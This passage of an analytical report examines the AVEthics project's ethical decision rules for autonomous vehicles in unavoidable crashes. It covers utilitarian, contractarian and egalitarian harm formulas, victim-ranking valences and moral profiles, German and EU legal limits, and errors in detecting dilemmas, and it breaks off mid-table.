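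The rule needs three inputs: the current state and the states that can follow it, the set of actions (all of which lead to a collision), and the transition probabilities. These inputs, together with the road users' masses and velocities, determine the expected harm to each person or vehicle under each action. The rule outputs a single action, which consists of an acceleration and a steering rate like any other action, so the controller can carry it out as usual.

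The deliberation stage doesn't use the state values, so lost time and traffic penalties can't affect its choice. Harm doesn't affect the state values either. In the 2020 version every collision has the same penalty, so the ordinary planner treats a 0.1 chance of having to scrape a barrier the same as a 0.1 chance of having to hit a child. The deliberation stage compares the two harms only once a collision is unavoidable, when it may no longer be possible to avoid the worse dilemma.

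### The three rules

De Moura and colleagues turned each of three ethical theories into a formula. They acknowledge that the theories need some adapting, because they were meant for people or whole societies. In the formulas, h_i(a) is the expected harm to road user i from action a.

The utilitarian rule follows John Stuart Mill's principle that an action is wrong in proportion to the unhappiness it produces. It selects the action with the least total harm:

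a = argmin Σ h_i(a)

The contractarian rule draws on John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. Rawls gives everyone an equal right to the greatest possible liberty, which the researchers translate as a right not to be targeted by the AV. He allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. The rule therefore starts from the action that spreads harm most equally, which is the one with the lowest standard deviation, σ:

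a_int = argmin σ(h(a))

From there it looks for an action that reduces the largest harm without making things worse for anyone else:

minimise max h_i(a), subject to h_j(a) ≤ h_j(a_int) for all other road users j

The egalitarian rule adds up the harms, like the utilitarian one, but multiplies each by a variance:

a = argmin Σ var_i(a) · h_i(a)

The paper doesn't define var_i precisely, but its published totals are consistent with var_i being the squared difference between road user i's harm and the average harm in the scene.

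In an example with invented numbers, the three rules select three different actions.

| Action | AV's passenger | Cyclist | Pedestrian | Total | σ | Variance-weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 3.8 | 228 |
| Straight on | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 1.4 | 12 |

Under the utilitarian rule, the AV goes left because that gives the lowest total harm. The contractarian rule starts from the option of going straight on, where the harms are equal. Under this rule, the AV turns right, because that lowers the largest harm from 5 to 4 and raises nobody's harm. Going left would raise the pedestrian's harm from 5 to 8, so the rule doesn't allow it. Under the egalitarian rule, the AV goes straight on, although turning right would be better for all three people.

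### What happened in the simulation

De Moura and colleagues tested the rules in their street scene, with the AV travelling at 4 m/s and two pedestrians crossing at 1 m/s. They shifted the oncoming car abruptly and placed both pedestrians 2.5 metres closer to the AV's starting point than in the earlier runs.

The AV hit a pedestrian under all three rules. The rules led to the same steering rate, 40 degrees per second away from the oncoming car, and differed only in the acceleration.

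| Rule | Acceleration | Harm to AV's occupants | First pedestrian | Oncoming car's occupants | Second pedestrian | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractarian | 0 | 0.383 | 4.38 | 0.730 | 4.00 | 4 m/s |
| Utilitarian | −1 m/s² | 0.364 | 3.90 | 0.694 | 0 | 3.1 m/s |
| Egalitarian | +1 m/s² | 0.431 | 4.91 | 0.824 | 4.60 | 4.5 m/s |

The harms are those the planner predicted when it chose the action. In the contractarian and utilitarian runs, the collision happened during the next plan. The utilitarian AV slowed to 3.5 m/s, sped up to 4 m/s to get clear of the car, and had slowed to 3.1 m/s when it hit the pedestrian. In the egalitarian run, the planner predicted that the AV would hit both pedestrians. De Moura and colleagues judge that the egalitarian rule performed worst.

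The harm formula largely explains why a pedestrian was hit every time. With the vulnerability constant set to 1, the total harm in a collision equals Δv, whether two cars share it or a pedestrian takes all of it. The utilitarian rule therefore selects the collision with the lowest Δv. Δv was about 10.6 m/s for the oncoming car and about 4.3 m/s for the first pedestrian. Hitting a pedestrian who is crossing in front of a slow vehicle will nearly always produce a lower Δv than hitting an oncoming car.

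At these speeds the choice may be defensible. The oncoming car's velocity would have changed by 6.9 m/s, not far below the companion paper's 7.78 m/s threshold for serious injury in a frontal crash. The pedestrian's velocity would have changed by 4.3 m/s, which is further below the 6.94 m/s threshold for pedestrians, although that threshold is probably too high. But the rules didn't use these thresholds, and would have led to the same comparison at speeds where the pedestrian would die.

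### The same action with different harms

The tables in the paper give different harms for the same action. These are the figures for slowing down while steering away from the car:

| Run | AV's occupants | First pedestrian | Oncoming car's occupants | Second pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractarian | 3.64 | 0 | 6.94 | 0 |
| Utilitarian | 0.364 | 3.90 | 0.694 | 0 |
| Egalitarian | 3.77 | 3.34 | 7.20 | 0 |

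In the contractarian run, this action leads to a crash with the car. In the utilitarian run, the AV mostly hits the first pedestrian instead, and the harm from the crash with the car is ten times smaller, as it would be if the probability of that crash had fallen from 1 to 0.1. De Moura and colleagues write that the AV was in the same state in both runs, but they don't explain the difference.

The difference matters because it affects what the simulation can show about the rules. Applying all three rules to each set of figures gives these results:

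| Figures from | Contractarian choice | Utilitarian choice | Egalitarian choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractarian run | Hold speed | Hold speed | Hold speed |
| Utilitarian run | Slow down | Slow down | Slow down |
| Egalitarian run | Hold speed | Hold speed | Speed up |

The contractarian and utilitarian rules select the same action every time, so the difference between hitting the pedestrian at 4 m/s and at 3.1 m/s comes from the harm values given to the rules, not from any difference between Rawls and Mill. Only the egalitarian rule led to a different choice. The paper lists only five or six of the fifteen actions for each run, so a complete list could change some of these results.

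Rules can also agree because one option is clearly best. *Ethical decision system for autonomous vehicles in unavoidable accident scenarios* (Millan Blanquel, 2021) describes a separate module with five ethical settings, which rank concerns about harm to the passengers and to others in different orders. In the simplest scene, all five settings turned the car left, where the expected severity was lowest. In a harder scene, the utilitarian setting kept the car on course, harming one person, while the Kantian and altruist settings turned it left to spare the pedestrians, at greater risk to the passengers. A fair test of the AVEthics rules would need scenes like the second one, with the same harms for every rule.

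### Objections to the rules

A common objection to egalitarian theories is that they favour levelling down, which means making some people worse off without making anyone better off. The egalitarian rule did exactly this in the simulation. These are two of the actions it compared:

| Action | AV's occupants | First pedestrian | Oncoming car's occupants | Second pedestrian | Variance-weighted total |
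|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0.385 | 4.69 | 0.735 | 0 | 50.00 |
| Speed up | 0.431 | 4.91 | 0.824 | 4.60 | 46.05 |

Speeding up is worse for everybody. It wins because harming the second pedestrian raises the average harm, bringing it closer to the first pedestrian's. Few egalitarians would accept this, since most also care about things besides equality.

De Moura and colleagues suggest that a measure other than variance might make the rule a workable compromise between the other two. In 2023, Evans and colleagues proposed the absolute difference from the average harm. On the figures above, this gives 16.1 for holding speed and 22.2 for speeding up, so the AV would have held its speed. But both measures, and therefore the total, are zero whenever everyone suffers the same harm, however severe. The AV would then choose an action that kills everyone in the scene over one that bruises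 a single person.

The contractarian rule is less exposed to this objection. Its choice in the simulation looks like levelling down because it put both pedestrians in danger, but sparing the second would have made the distribution slightly more equal, lowering σ from 1.83 to 1.76. A hypothetical option that gave the second pedestrian a harm of 1.83 and left everyone else's unchanged would have lowered σ further, to 1.57, so the search for the most equal action can still favour hurting someone for no benefit. The next step corrects this if another action reduces the largest harm and makes nobody else worse off, as in the invented example. It does not favour sparing the second pedestrian if the first pedestrian's harm, which is the largest, stays the same.

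The rule can also prevent a large reduction in one person's harm because it would slightly increase another's. Suppose braking gives the AV's passenger a harm of 5 and a cyclist 6, while swerving gives the passenger 5.5 and the cyclist 3. The rule starts with braking because the harms are more equal. Swerving would halve the cyclist's harm and reduce the largest harm in the scene, but the AV brakes because swerving would raise the passenger's harm by half a point.

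Utilitarian totals have the opposite weakness, since they ignore who bears the harm. In the invented example, the pedestrian suffers all of it because this lowers the total harm by one point. *Algorithmic decision-making in AVs* (2019), a review of the ethical and technical literature, warns that algorithms of this kind disregard equity and fairness and can allocate risk in biased ways. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the utilitarian approach can come close to targeting one road user to save all the others, and they present the egalitarian rule as an answer. In the simulation, the first pedestrian bore 3.90 of the total harm of 4.96, but hitting the car would have done its occupants more harm than the pedestrian suffered, so the pedestrian was not sacrificed merely to lower the total.

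The utilitarian rule isn't fully utilitarian either, because it counts each vehicle as one road user regardless of how many people are inside. A bus with forty passengers and a car with one driver would each contribute a single number to the total. Counting everyone's pain equally would require multiplying that number by the number of people in the vehicle.

De Moura and colleagues don't recommend any of the three rules. They think such formulas are not enough, because some actions may be morally unjustifiable even when they minimise harm. For such actions, they want firm rules about duty alongside the calculation.

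### The 2023 restrictions

Evans and colleagues added such limits to the contractarian rule in 2023:

- The AV must keep to the traffic code, even in a dilemma.
- It must not endanger road users who had no part in the events that led to the dilemma.
- It should minimise the largest expected harm, as long as everyone else's stays below a danger threshold.

The threshold replaces the requirement that nobody else's harm may increase. With a threshold of 7, the AV in the example above could swerve, since the passenger's harm of 5.5 is acceptable. Evans and colleagues suggest basing the threshold on the probability of serious injury, but note that the necessary crash data are mostly in private databases. If the AV can't bring everyone below the threshold, it uses the valences to choose whose harm to reduce first. The 2023 versions of the utilitarian and egalitarian rules also weight each person's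 harm by valence.

The rule protects uninvolved people, such as those on the pavement, because they may not know what is happening on the road and haven't chosen to take part in it. The chapter suggests, for example, banning the AV from the pavement in any situation. That is simple to program, but it would also rule out escape routes that hurt nobody. In one of the 2020 runs, the AV avoided a crash only by mounting the pavement, so under a strict ban it would have hit someone or something, even if the pavement was empty. A ban that applied only when people were on or near the pavement would protect them just as well, if the AV could detect them reliably.

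The traffic restriction conflicts with the project's earlier position. In the 2020 companion paper, Evans and colleagues held that avoiding harm to people takes precedence over the traffic code in a dilemma, and that the AV must return to a safe state after breaking the code. Suppose an AV can either stay in its lane and hit a pedestrian or cross a solid line and hit an empty parked car. It should cross the line under the 2020 principle, but it has to stay in its lane under the 2023 contractarian rule.

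The 2023 chapter justifies the change by arguing that the traffic code settles conflicting claims in normal driving, so an AV that abandons it in an emergency gives anyone hurt as a result grounds to call the decision unfair, and perhaps to sue. This argument has some force if the other lane is occupied, because an oncoming driver has relied on the line and may reasonably object to an AV that crosses it to save someone else. If there is only a parked car on the other side, nobody has that objection, and the pedestrian has a much stronger one to an AV that stays in its lane, so the 2020 priority seems right for that case. The chapter presents the restriction as part of one rule among several, so the two positions can coexist in the project, but a manufacturer would have to choose between them.

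The restrictions could also rule out every action on the list, all of which already lead to a collision. For example, an AV may be able to avoid a group of pedestrians only by crossing a solid line, and avoid the oncoming car only by running a red light. The chapter covers what to do when every harm is above the threshold, but not when every action is illegal or endangers a bystander.

### Other separate modules

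Designers of other machines have also put ethical rules in a separate module. The roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues designed an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons. According to de Moura and colleagues, it turns evidence about the situation into logical statements and checks them against mandatory constraints. *Embedded ethics* (Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, 2018) describes Arkin's wider design, in which the constraints come from the laws of war. Another component, the ethical adaptor, can make the constraints stricter, but not looser, in response to the results of the weapon's actions.

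The governor and the AVEthics stage have different jobs. The governor checks actions against prohibitions, and a weapon usually has the option of not firing. An AV in a dilemma has no such option, because braking or doing nothing also ends in a collision. Bonnemains and colleagues say that a system based only on rules can't reach a decision when the rules contradict each other. They say ranking the rules can settle ordinary conflicts, such as one between a motorway's minimum speed and a lower maximum on ice, but not a real dilemma.

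The normative supervisor, a module developed in Vienna, has a procedure for cases where no action is permitted. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, place it in the control loop of a program that has already learned its task. The supervisor translates the current situation and the applicable norms into defeasible deontic logic, a formal language for obligations and permissions that allows for exceptions. A theorem prover then works out which actions comply, and the program picks the one that ranks highest by what it has learned. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) describes a "lesser evil" component that searches for the action that violates the norms least when none complies.

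This resembles the AVEthics branch, with an ordinary procedure for most situations and a fallback for those with no acceptable option. But the supervisor compares breaches of norms, whereas the AVEthics stage compares physical harms. If the only relevant norm is "do not hit anyone", hitting a pedestrian at walking pace and at 50 km/h are the same violation. To distinguish them, the designers would have to write norms for degrees of injury, which would require estimates like those in the harm formula. The supervisor is better suited to dilemmas that involve only traffic offences, such as the AV stuck on a junction, where the AVEthics stage has no harm to compare.

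The supervisor can also influence what a program learns. Neufeld used it during training to decide which actions to punish, and found that this worked regardless of the size of the punishment. That would avoid some of the trial and error in setting a collision penalty, but the method still depends on someone having written down the right norms.

In other recent work, the rule comes from training. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) adds a component to a driving system after its main training and shapes it with human feedback. One version aims to minimise casualties, and the other follows Kant's prohibition on using people merely as a means, whatever the outcome. The paper reports that one theory is easier to learn than the other under human supervision. With such a component, the designers don't have to choose a formula for harm, but they give up the transparency of the AVEthics rules. Those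 rules are short formulas applied to published numbers, so anyone can recalculate the choice and find out, for instance, that the egalitarian rule made everyone worse off.

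## Whose safety counts for more: valences, profiles and legal limits

The three rules of de Moura and colleagues give equal harms equal weight, whoever suffers them. The project's companion paper, by Evans and colleagues, adds a ranking of people. Under its Ethical Valence Theory, everyone on the scene, including passengers, has a claim to safety that grows stronger with the severity of their likely injury. Each person also has a valence, a rank or weight that expresses how much social acceptability adds to their claim. When the AV can't satisfy every claim, it follows a moral profile, a rule its designers chose in advance for settling conflicts between its passengers and everyone else.

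A claim is a reason for the AV to act in a certain way, and a stronger reason can outweigh it. Evans and colleagues compare claims one person at a time and don't add them up, so many minor injuries can't outweigh one serious injury. They take this restriction from contractualism, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory that a principle is acceptable only if nobody could reasonably reject it. In the AVEthics version, the designers rather than the vehicle apply this test.

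### A sample hierarchy

The paper gives an example that ranks people by age and type of road user, with A as the highest class.

| Class | Age | Road user |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0–18 | Pedestrian |
| B | 65 and over | Pedestrian |
| C | 0–18 | Vehicle passenger |
| D | 65 and over | Vehicle passenger |
| E | 18–65 | Pedestrian |
| F | 18–65 | Vehicle passenger |

Within each age group, people on foot rank above people in vehicles. But a 40-year-old on foot ranks below a 17-year-old in a car, even though the pedestrian, unlike the teenager, has no protection.

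When the AV compares groups, it gives priority to the one with more people in a high class. A car carrying a child and a pensioner (C and D) therefore outranks one carrying a child and an adult (C and F). As worded, the rule would also put one child on foot above a bus carrying thirty children, since nobody on the bus is in class A. Within a class, though, the rule counts people, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal to add up claims.

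### Two profiles at two speeds

The paper defines two moral profiles:

- Risk-averse altruism. The AV protects the road user with the highest valence, as long as the risk to its own passengers isn't severe.
- Threshold egoism. The AV protects its own passengers, as long as the risk to road users with a higher valence isn't severe.

A risk is severe if Δv is above the limit for serious injury, which is 6.94 m/s for a pedestrian and 7.78 m/s for a frontal crash with a car or a wall.

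Evans and colleagues tried both profiles in their scene with the oncoming Citroën, the pedestrian and the wall. The pedestrian is a child (class A) and ranks first. The Citroën carries a child and someone over 65 (C and D) and ranks second. The AV carries a child and two adults (C, F and F) and ranks third. These are the published figures, with the expected harm to each party:

| AV's speed | Collision with | Δv (m/s) | AV's occupants | Citroën's occupants | Pedestrian |
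|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | Citroën | 23.1 | 7.02 | 15.12 | 1.57 |
| 15 m/s | Pedestrian | 14.1 | 2.46 | 1.68 | 12.57 |
| 15 m/s | Wall | 14.2 | 12.64 | 0 | 1.57 |
| 7.5 m/s | Citroën | 14.87 | 4.08 | 9.76 | 0.56 |
| 7.5 m/s | Pedestrian | 5.63 | 1.12 | 1.08 | 4.51 |
| 7.5 m/s | Wall | 6.07 | 4.86 | 0 | 0.56 |

At 15 m/s, Δv is above the limit in all three collisions. Under risk-averse altruism, the AV may no longer put the child first, so it minimises the harm to its own passengers. Their harm is lowest, at 2.46, when the AV hits the child, so it hits the child. Under threshold egoism, the AV may no longer put its passengers first, so it minimises the harm to the people who rank above them. Hitting the wall is best for the Citroën's occupants and no worse for the child than hitting the Citroën, so the AV hits the wall.

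At 7.5 m/s, only the crash with the Citroën exceeds the limit, so the AV can hit either the child pedestrian or the wall. The altruist AV now prioritises the child and hits the wall, which lowers the child's expected harm from 4.51 to 0.56. The egoist AV prioritises its passengers and hits the child, which lowers the passengers' expected harm from 4.86 to 1.12.

### Why the choices reverse

Each profile gives one side priority unless the collision the other side would face exceeds a limit. At 7.5 m/s, the passengers can be expected to bear a crash into the wall, so the altruist AV accepts it to protect the child. At 15 m/s they can't, so the altruist AV puts the passengers first. The egoist AV puts the passengers first at 7.5 m/s, when a collision with the child is below the limit, but puts the child first at 15 m/s, when the collision would exceed it.

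The paper's test uses the Δv of each collision, regardless of who is injured. It therefore counts hitting the child as a serious risk to the AV too, even though the model assigns the passengers no harm from that collision. In this scene the mistake makes no difference at 15 m/s, because only hitting the child spares the passengers a severe crash and only hitting the wall spares everybody else.

The names of the profiles are misleading at ordinary city speeds. The limit for the wall is 28 km/h, so under the "altruism" profile, an AV that can't slow down to about that speed before impact will hit the child. The switch is also abrupt: the AV hits the wall if that crash has a Δv of 7.7 m/s but runs over the child if it is 7.8 m/s, although hardly anything has changed for either side.

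The outcome therefore depends heavily on where the designers set the limit. If they used Autoliv's higher estimate of 55 km/h (about 15.3 m/s) for cars and walls, the wall crash at 14.2 m/s would not be severe, and the altruist AV would spare the child at both speeds. Choosing between the two injury estimates is a technical question, but it matters as much here as choosing between altruism and egoism.

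The profiles also give valences more influence than the theory does. In the theory, a valence adds to the strength of a claim, so a serious injury to a low-ranked person could still outweigh a trivial one to a high-ranked person. The altruist profile puts rank first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one action gives a child a harm of 0.5 and an adult pedestrian a harm of 6, while another gives the child 1 and the adult 0. If the passengers are safe either way, the AV takes the first action and badly hurts the adult to reduce the child's harm by 0.5. The weights that Evans and colleagues introduced in 2023 would avoid this, because they multiply harm instead of setting an order of priority.

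Evans and colleagues present the profiles as examples and accept that many compromises between them are possible. They defend some partiality towards passengers by arguing that people expect a vehicle acting on their behalf to favour them and their families. A vehicle that never did so might be morally superior in theory but unacceptable to its passengers. The vehicle does not act on behalf of pedestrians, however, and the argument gives them no reason to accept its partiality. Evans and colleagues answer that being a passenger is relevant but must not be the only fact that counts. In their 2023 chapter, they add that designers should keep reviewing profiles and valences as public opinion and the law change.

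### Discrimination and the recognition of age

The most obvious objection is that the AV would treat people differently because of who they are. The 2020 paper mentions age, gender, height, health, income and occupation as possible criteria. Evans and colleagues concede that the theory "quite clearly discriminates between different road users" and conflicts with prominent ethical guidelines. They suggest that ranking people only by how exposed they are, for example as cyclists or pedestrians, may satisfy strict rules. This restriction makes the theory easier to defend but limits what valences can do, since Evans and colleagues expect finer criteria to track public opinion more closely.

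In 2023, Evans and colleagues replied that a valence should bring in vulnerability, fairness or liability where considering physical harm alone would lead to an unacceptable decision, and should not measure a person's popularity. Vulnerability is a good reason to protect a child, but the harm estimate is already supposed to include it. An elderly pedestrian's greater risk of dying already strengthens her claim to protection, so giving her a high valence for frailty would count it twice. They recognise that age can enter through either the harm estimate or the valence, and ask designers to specify which they mean.

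Age is in one respect a less offensive criterion than gender or income. Everyone has been a child and most people expect to grow old, so an age ranking gives most people a similar share of priority and disadvantage over a lifetime, though someone who dies at 40 because of the ranking doesn't get that balance.

The AV would also have to recognise these features in a fraction of a second. The 2020 paper says that object classification software can detect age, gender and helmets, but gives no error rates. The sample hierarchy is very sensitive to mistakes. If the software judges a 17-year-old pedestrian to be 19, she drops from class A to class E.

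In the scene at 15 m/s, this mistake could be fatal. The AV has a child on board, so its passengers outrank an adult on foot. Threshold egoism, as the paper defines it, limits the AV only by the risk to people who rank above its passengers, and the pedestrian is no longer one of them. Hitting her would do the passengers the least harm without putting the Citroën's occupants at severe risk. A two-year error in her age therefore makes the AV hit her instead of the wall. The Citroën's ranking depends on equally uncertain information about its occupants. Evans and colleagues suggest that vehicles could send each other such data, but this would help only if both vehicles were connected and the data were correct.

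### The helmet problem

In Goodall's example, an AV that minimises damage would hit a motorcyclist wearing a helmet rather than one without. Such a criterion can also change how people behave. If riders learn that AVs choose this way, some may stop wearing helmets to avoid being hit. Total harm on the road could then rise even though each individual decision reduced it.

If the AV instead hits the rider without a helmet, it seems to punish him for breaking the law, and the punishment is far out of proportion to the offence. Evans and colleagues call this an uncomfortable form of technological paternalism.

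They offer two replies. Designers could ignore helmets, despite their clear effect on injury, or survey the public on how to settle the matter. The first reply works only if designers leave helmets out of the harm estimate as well as the valences. Otherwise, the AV will still be biased towards hitting the better-protected rider. The second depends on people foreseeing how riders will behave in response, which designers can't learn by asking what seems fair.

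### Public preferences as a source of weights

Evans and colleagues based their sample hierarchy on recent studies of Western preferences for sparing the young and the vulnerable. They cite the Moral Machine, an online survey published in 2018 about whom AVs should spare in unavoidable crashes. They consult the public because AVs can bring their expected safety benefits only if people use them, and people may refuse to use vehicles whose decisions they find repugnant.

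They also see the danger in copying public opinion. People are biased, and preferences differ between cultures. One society may give priority to the old, while another may be more willing to sacrifice them. Valences based on local surveys would reproduce such differences. By 2023, they were describing the Moral Machine as arguably a measure of popularity, which undermines the evidence behind their earlier ranking.

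The contractualist part of the theory raises a deeper problem, because it gives weight to a person's reasonable objection however many people are on the other side. A survey showing that most people would spare a child before an adult therefore doesn't establish that the adult has no reasonable objection. Evans and colleagues try to contain the problem by keeping claims separate from valences, so that opinion never decides alone. They leave open what designers should do if the survey data are unrepresentative or if using them would undermine civil or human rights.

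The 2023 chapter suggests fitting the weights to selected dilemma situations. This would make the weights consistent, but somebody still has to decide which result is desirable in each situation, and a legislature has more right to decide that than a manufacturer.

### What German rules allow

The German transport minister appointed a commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and industry representatives to draw up guidelines. Its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), sets out twenty rules. They don't bind manufacturers, but rule 9 applies directly to valences. In an unavoidable accident, it prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another.

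Germany has since put part of this into law. *Autonomes Fahren*, a May 2026 account by the parliamentary research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), describes section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, which covers vehicles that drive themselves within approved areas. These vehicles must have an accident-avoidance system that gives the highest priority to protecting human life when it has to choose between different kinds of damage. If the system cannot avoid endangering one life or another, it may not weight those lives by personal characteristics.

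| Weight | Ethics Commission (2017) | Section 1e |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender or physical constitution | Forbidden | Forbidden when lives are at stake |
| People above property | Required | Required for human life |
| Pedestrians above vehicle passengers | Not expressly forbidden | Not expressly forbidden |
| The AV's passengers above others | Limited: uninvolved people must not be sacrificed | No express rule |
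| A larger group above a smaller one | Limited: general programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable | No express rule |

The sample hierarchy is therefore unlawful for such vehicles in Germany wherever lives are at stake. Without the age groups, it has only two classes, with pedestrians above passengers, so the Citroën's occupants no longer outrank the AV's. This changes one of the four choices in the paper's scene, the one made at 15 m/s under threshold egoism. Hitting the Citroën or the wall is equally good for the pedestrian, but hitting the Citroën is better for the AV's passengers, so the AV hits the Citroën. The Citroën's two occupants then have an expected harm of 15.12 instead of zero. Removing the discriminatory age criterion makes the ranking fairer in one way, but the remaining rule can still shift harm onto someone else.

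Whether designers may use age to predict injury is less clear. The commission's ban on "any distinction" seems to cover it. Section 1e bans weighting people by personal features, but a designer could argue that a higher injury estimate is a fact about the crash rather than a weight. That argument has some merit if the estimate rests on good data, although the effect on the person who loses priority would be the same.

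The 2023 reward gives each person a constant weight, in ordinary driving as well as in unavoidable crashes. In ordinary driving, keeping further away from a child than from an adult doesn't breach rule 9, which concerns unavoidable accidents. Under rule 5, driving should be defensive and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable people. But to comply in Germany, designers would have to weight the two settings separately and drop the age component once a crash is unavoidable.

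The commission reasons that programming vehicles to minimise the number of victims can be in everyone's interest if it lowers the risk to every road user equally and is fixed before anyone knows who will be hurt. It compares this with vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. An age hierarchy does not meet these conditions, because it lowers the risk to children by raising the risk to adults. Despite its reasoning about minimising victims, the commission does not allow a vehicle to sacrifice one person to save several. Where several lives are already under threat, some members thought the vehicle should save as many as possible, but the commission reached no consensus and recommended further study.

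It takes a similarly divided view of passengers. Nobody has a duty to give up their life for others, so passengers don't automatically come second. But those who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't. Risk-averse altruism follows the first principle by sparing passengers a severe crash. At 15 m/s it may break the second, depending on whether a child crossing the road counts as taking part in creating those risks. More generally, Rule 8 holds that a decision between one life and another depends too much on the actual situation for anyone to program it in a way that is beyond ethical question.

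### European approval and the French committee

The EU approves automated driving systems for the whole Union. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages explain that Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles in three settings: transport within a set area, journeys along a fixed route between two hubs, and automated parking. Manufacturers can so far obtain approval only for small series of up to 1,500 vehicles a year. Valences based on local opinion don't fit well with Union-wide approval, because a vehicle tuned to one country's ranking of old and young people could operate in a country with the opposite ranking, unless its software changed the ranking at the border.

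France, where AVEthics began, has taken no official position on the choice of victim. Its national digital-ethics committee (CNPEN) discussed the subject in *Ethical Issues Regarding “Autonomous Vehicles”* (2021) and said it was making no specific recommendation. It regarded the dilemma as a thought experiment about human choices and said it leaves out technical limits such as uncertain data and the time available. It also objected to describing a vehicle's computation as a decision to kill.

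The committee nevertheless listed five options, which could be combined, in case the question ever arose in practice. Local authorities could ban AVs from some areor confine them to separate lanes. Designers could make the vehicle's choice random, or they could write explicit rules, which the committee thought should then be part of legislation. They could also design the control software so that it doesn't treat the dilemma as a separate category.

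A random choice would avoid ranking anyone, and it has some appeal when the harms are equal. When they aren't, it risks serious injuries that the AV could avoid. In the paper's scene at 7.5 m/s, an AV choosing among the three collisions with equal probability would hit the child one time in three, although hitting the wall would seriously injure nobody. A random choice would also conflict with the German requirement to put human life before property if one of the options was hitting an empty parked car. The AVEthics design needs explicit rules, and CNPEN adds that they must be feasible to compute. The last possibility would remove the need for a dilemma detector.

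## Missed dilemmas and false alarms

Keeping the detector means accepting that it will sometimes be wrong. In the 2020 companion paper, Evans and colleagues want the AV to classify its situation at every step of its trajectory, so it could make a mistake in any planning cycle. Each cycle has four possible outcomes, plus a fifth in which a correct report comes too late.

| Outcome | Actual situation | Report | What the AV does |
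|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | Dilemma | Dilemma | The deliberation stage compares the harms and picks a collision |
| Missed dilemma | Dilemma | No dilemma | The ordinary planner stays in control and a collision follows |
| False alarm | A collision-free action exists | Dilemma | The deliberation stage takes over and may pick a collision |
| Correct all-clear | A collision-free action exists | No dilemma | The ordinary planner picks a collision-free action |
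| Late detection | Dilemma | Dilemma, just before impact | The deliberation stage takes over with little left to change |

### What each error does

The outcome of a missed dilemma depends on why the planner missed it. If the planner predicted the collisions but rated one as too unlikely to count, it uses the ordinary reward to choose an action, and whom the AV hits may depend on lost time or the penalty for crossing a road line.

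Failing to detect a person is worse. Suppose a car is to the left, a wall is to the right, and a pedestrian whom the sensors have missed is straight ahead. The planner predicts that only going straight will avoid a collision, so it discards the other actions and drives at the pedestrian. In this situation, avoiding predicted collisions more strictly makes the planner more likely to hit the pedestrian.

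The detector can report a dilemma correctly only if it finds an obstacle in the way of every possible action. In a hypothetical case where three obstacles block the AV's three possible actions, if the AV recognises each obstacle with a probability of 0.95 and the errors are independent, it recognises all three with a probability of 0.95³, or about 0.86. It would miss about one such dilemma in seven.

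A false alarm can cause a crash on a road where nobody was in danger. In the companion paper's scene at 7.5 m/s, the AV with the altruist profile hits the wall to spare a child. If the "child" were a reflection in a shop window, the AV would crash with its passengers when it could have driven straight on.

Some false alarms do no damage. In the earlier example of a gap between an oncoming car and a pedestrian, steering for the gap had a 0.44 chance of collision, so a threshold of 0.4 classed the situation as a dilemma. If every collision had a harm of 10, the gap would have an expected harm of 4.4 and every other action at least 9.3. A rule that minimises total harm would still steer for the gap. A profile that puts passengers first might not, because missing the gap could mean hitting the car, whereas the model treats hitting a pedestrian as harmless to the passengers.

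An AV that detects a dilemma late has less time to make the crash less severe. If it is travelling at 15 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s² for one second before impact, it hits at 7 m/s, close to the companion paper's threshold for serious injury to a pedestrian. If it brakes for only half a second, it hits at 11 m/s. The AVEthics planner follows each plan for one second, so a person who appears just after a plan begins may not affect the driving for almost a second, not counting computing time.

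### Where the errors come from

De Moura and colleagues treat the positions and movements of all road users as known, so their simulation can't produce perception errors. But an AV on the road works with uncertain inputs, as *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) notes when it lists the usual criticisms of trolley cases.

A small error in a pedestrian's estimated position can cause a false alarm or a missed dilemma. The simulated AV is 1.65 metres wide. If the only way out is a gap of 1.9 metres and the planner places the pedestrian beside it 30 centimetres too far into the gap, the gap appears to be 1.6 metres wide and the detector reports a dilemma that doesn't exist. The same error in the other direction makes a 1.5-metre gap appear to be 1.8 metres wide, so the detector misses the dilemma and the AV drives into someone.

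Misclassification has a less direct effect. If an AV mistakes a pedestrian for a post, the overlap test can still find the collision because the AV has detected an object in its path. But the AV will predict that the object stays still and compare the harms as if nobody were there. The crashes of an Uber test vehicle in 2018 and a Cruise robotaxi in 2023, which the next section covers, both involved errors in tracking a person.

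Even with perfect sensors, the prediction can be wrong. A pedestrian at the kerb may wait or step out. The software can miss a dilemma if it predicts only that she waits, or raise a false alarm if it predicts only that she steps out. *Mode Collapse Happens* (2025), described in the section on detection, looks at failures of this type, in which software predicts only one outcome of an encounter when it ought to predict several.

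A short list of candidate actions, like the AVEthics list without hard braking, can only add false alarms. It also makes false alarms harder to recover from, because the deliberation stage chooses from the same list and can't select the missing action.

De Moura and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when their AV picked up too much speed. A single left-turn action was then enough to create a dilemma, so the planner turned right instead. The actions and their duration were fixed, but their effects depended on speed. For a given steering movement, the distance the AV moves sideways grows roughly with the square of its speed, so it moves 8 centimetres in the first half second at 4 m/s and 32 centimetres at 8 m/s. At higher speeds, the few steering options land far apart, and the search misses a safe path between them. The researchers conclude that the actions, or the time the AV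 spends on each, should depend on its speed.

### What the short horizon did in the simulation

De Moura and colleagues also tested whether the AV would cause accidents when no dilemma was staged. They changed the oncoming car's starting point and, in some runs, the direction in which one pedestrian crossed.

| Oncoming car starts at | Pedestrian walks | Four steps (2 seconds) | Five steps (2.5 seconds) |
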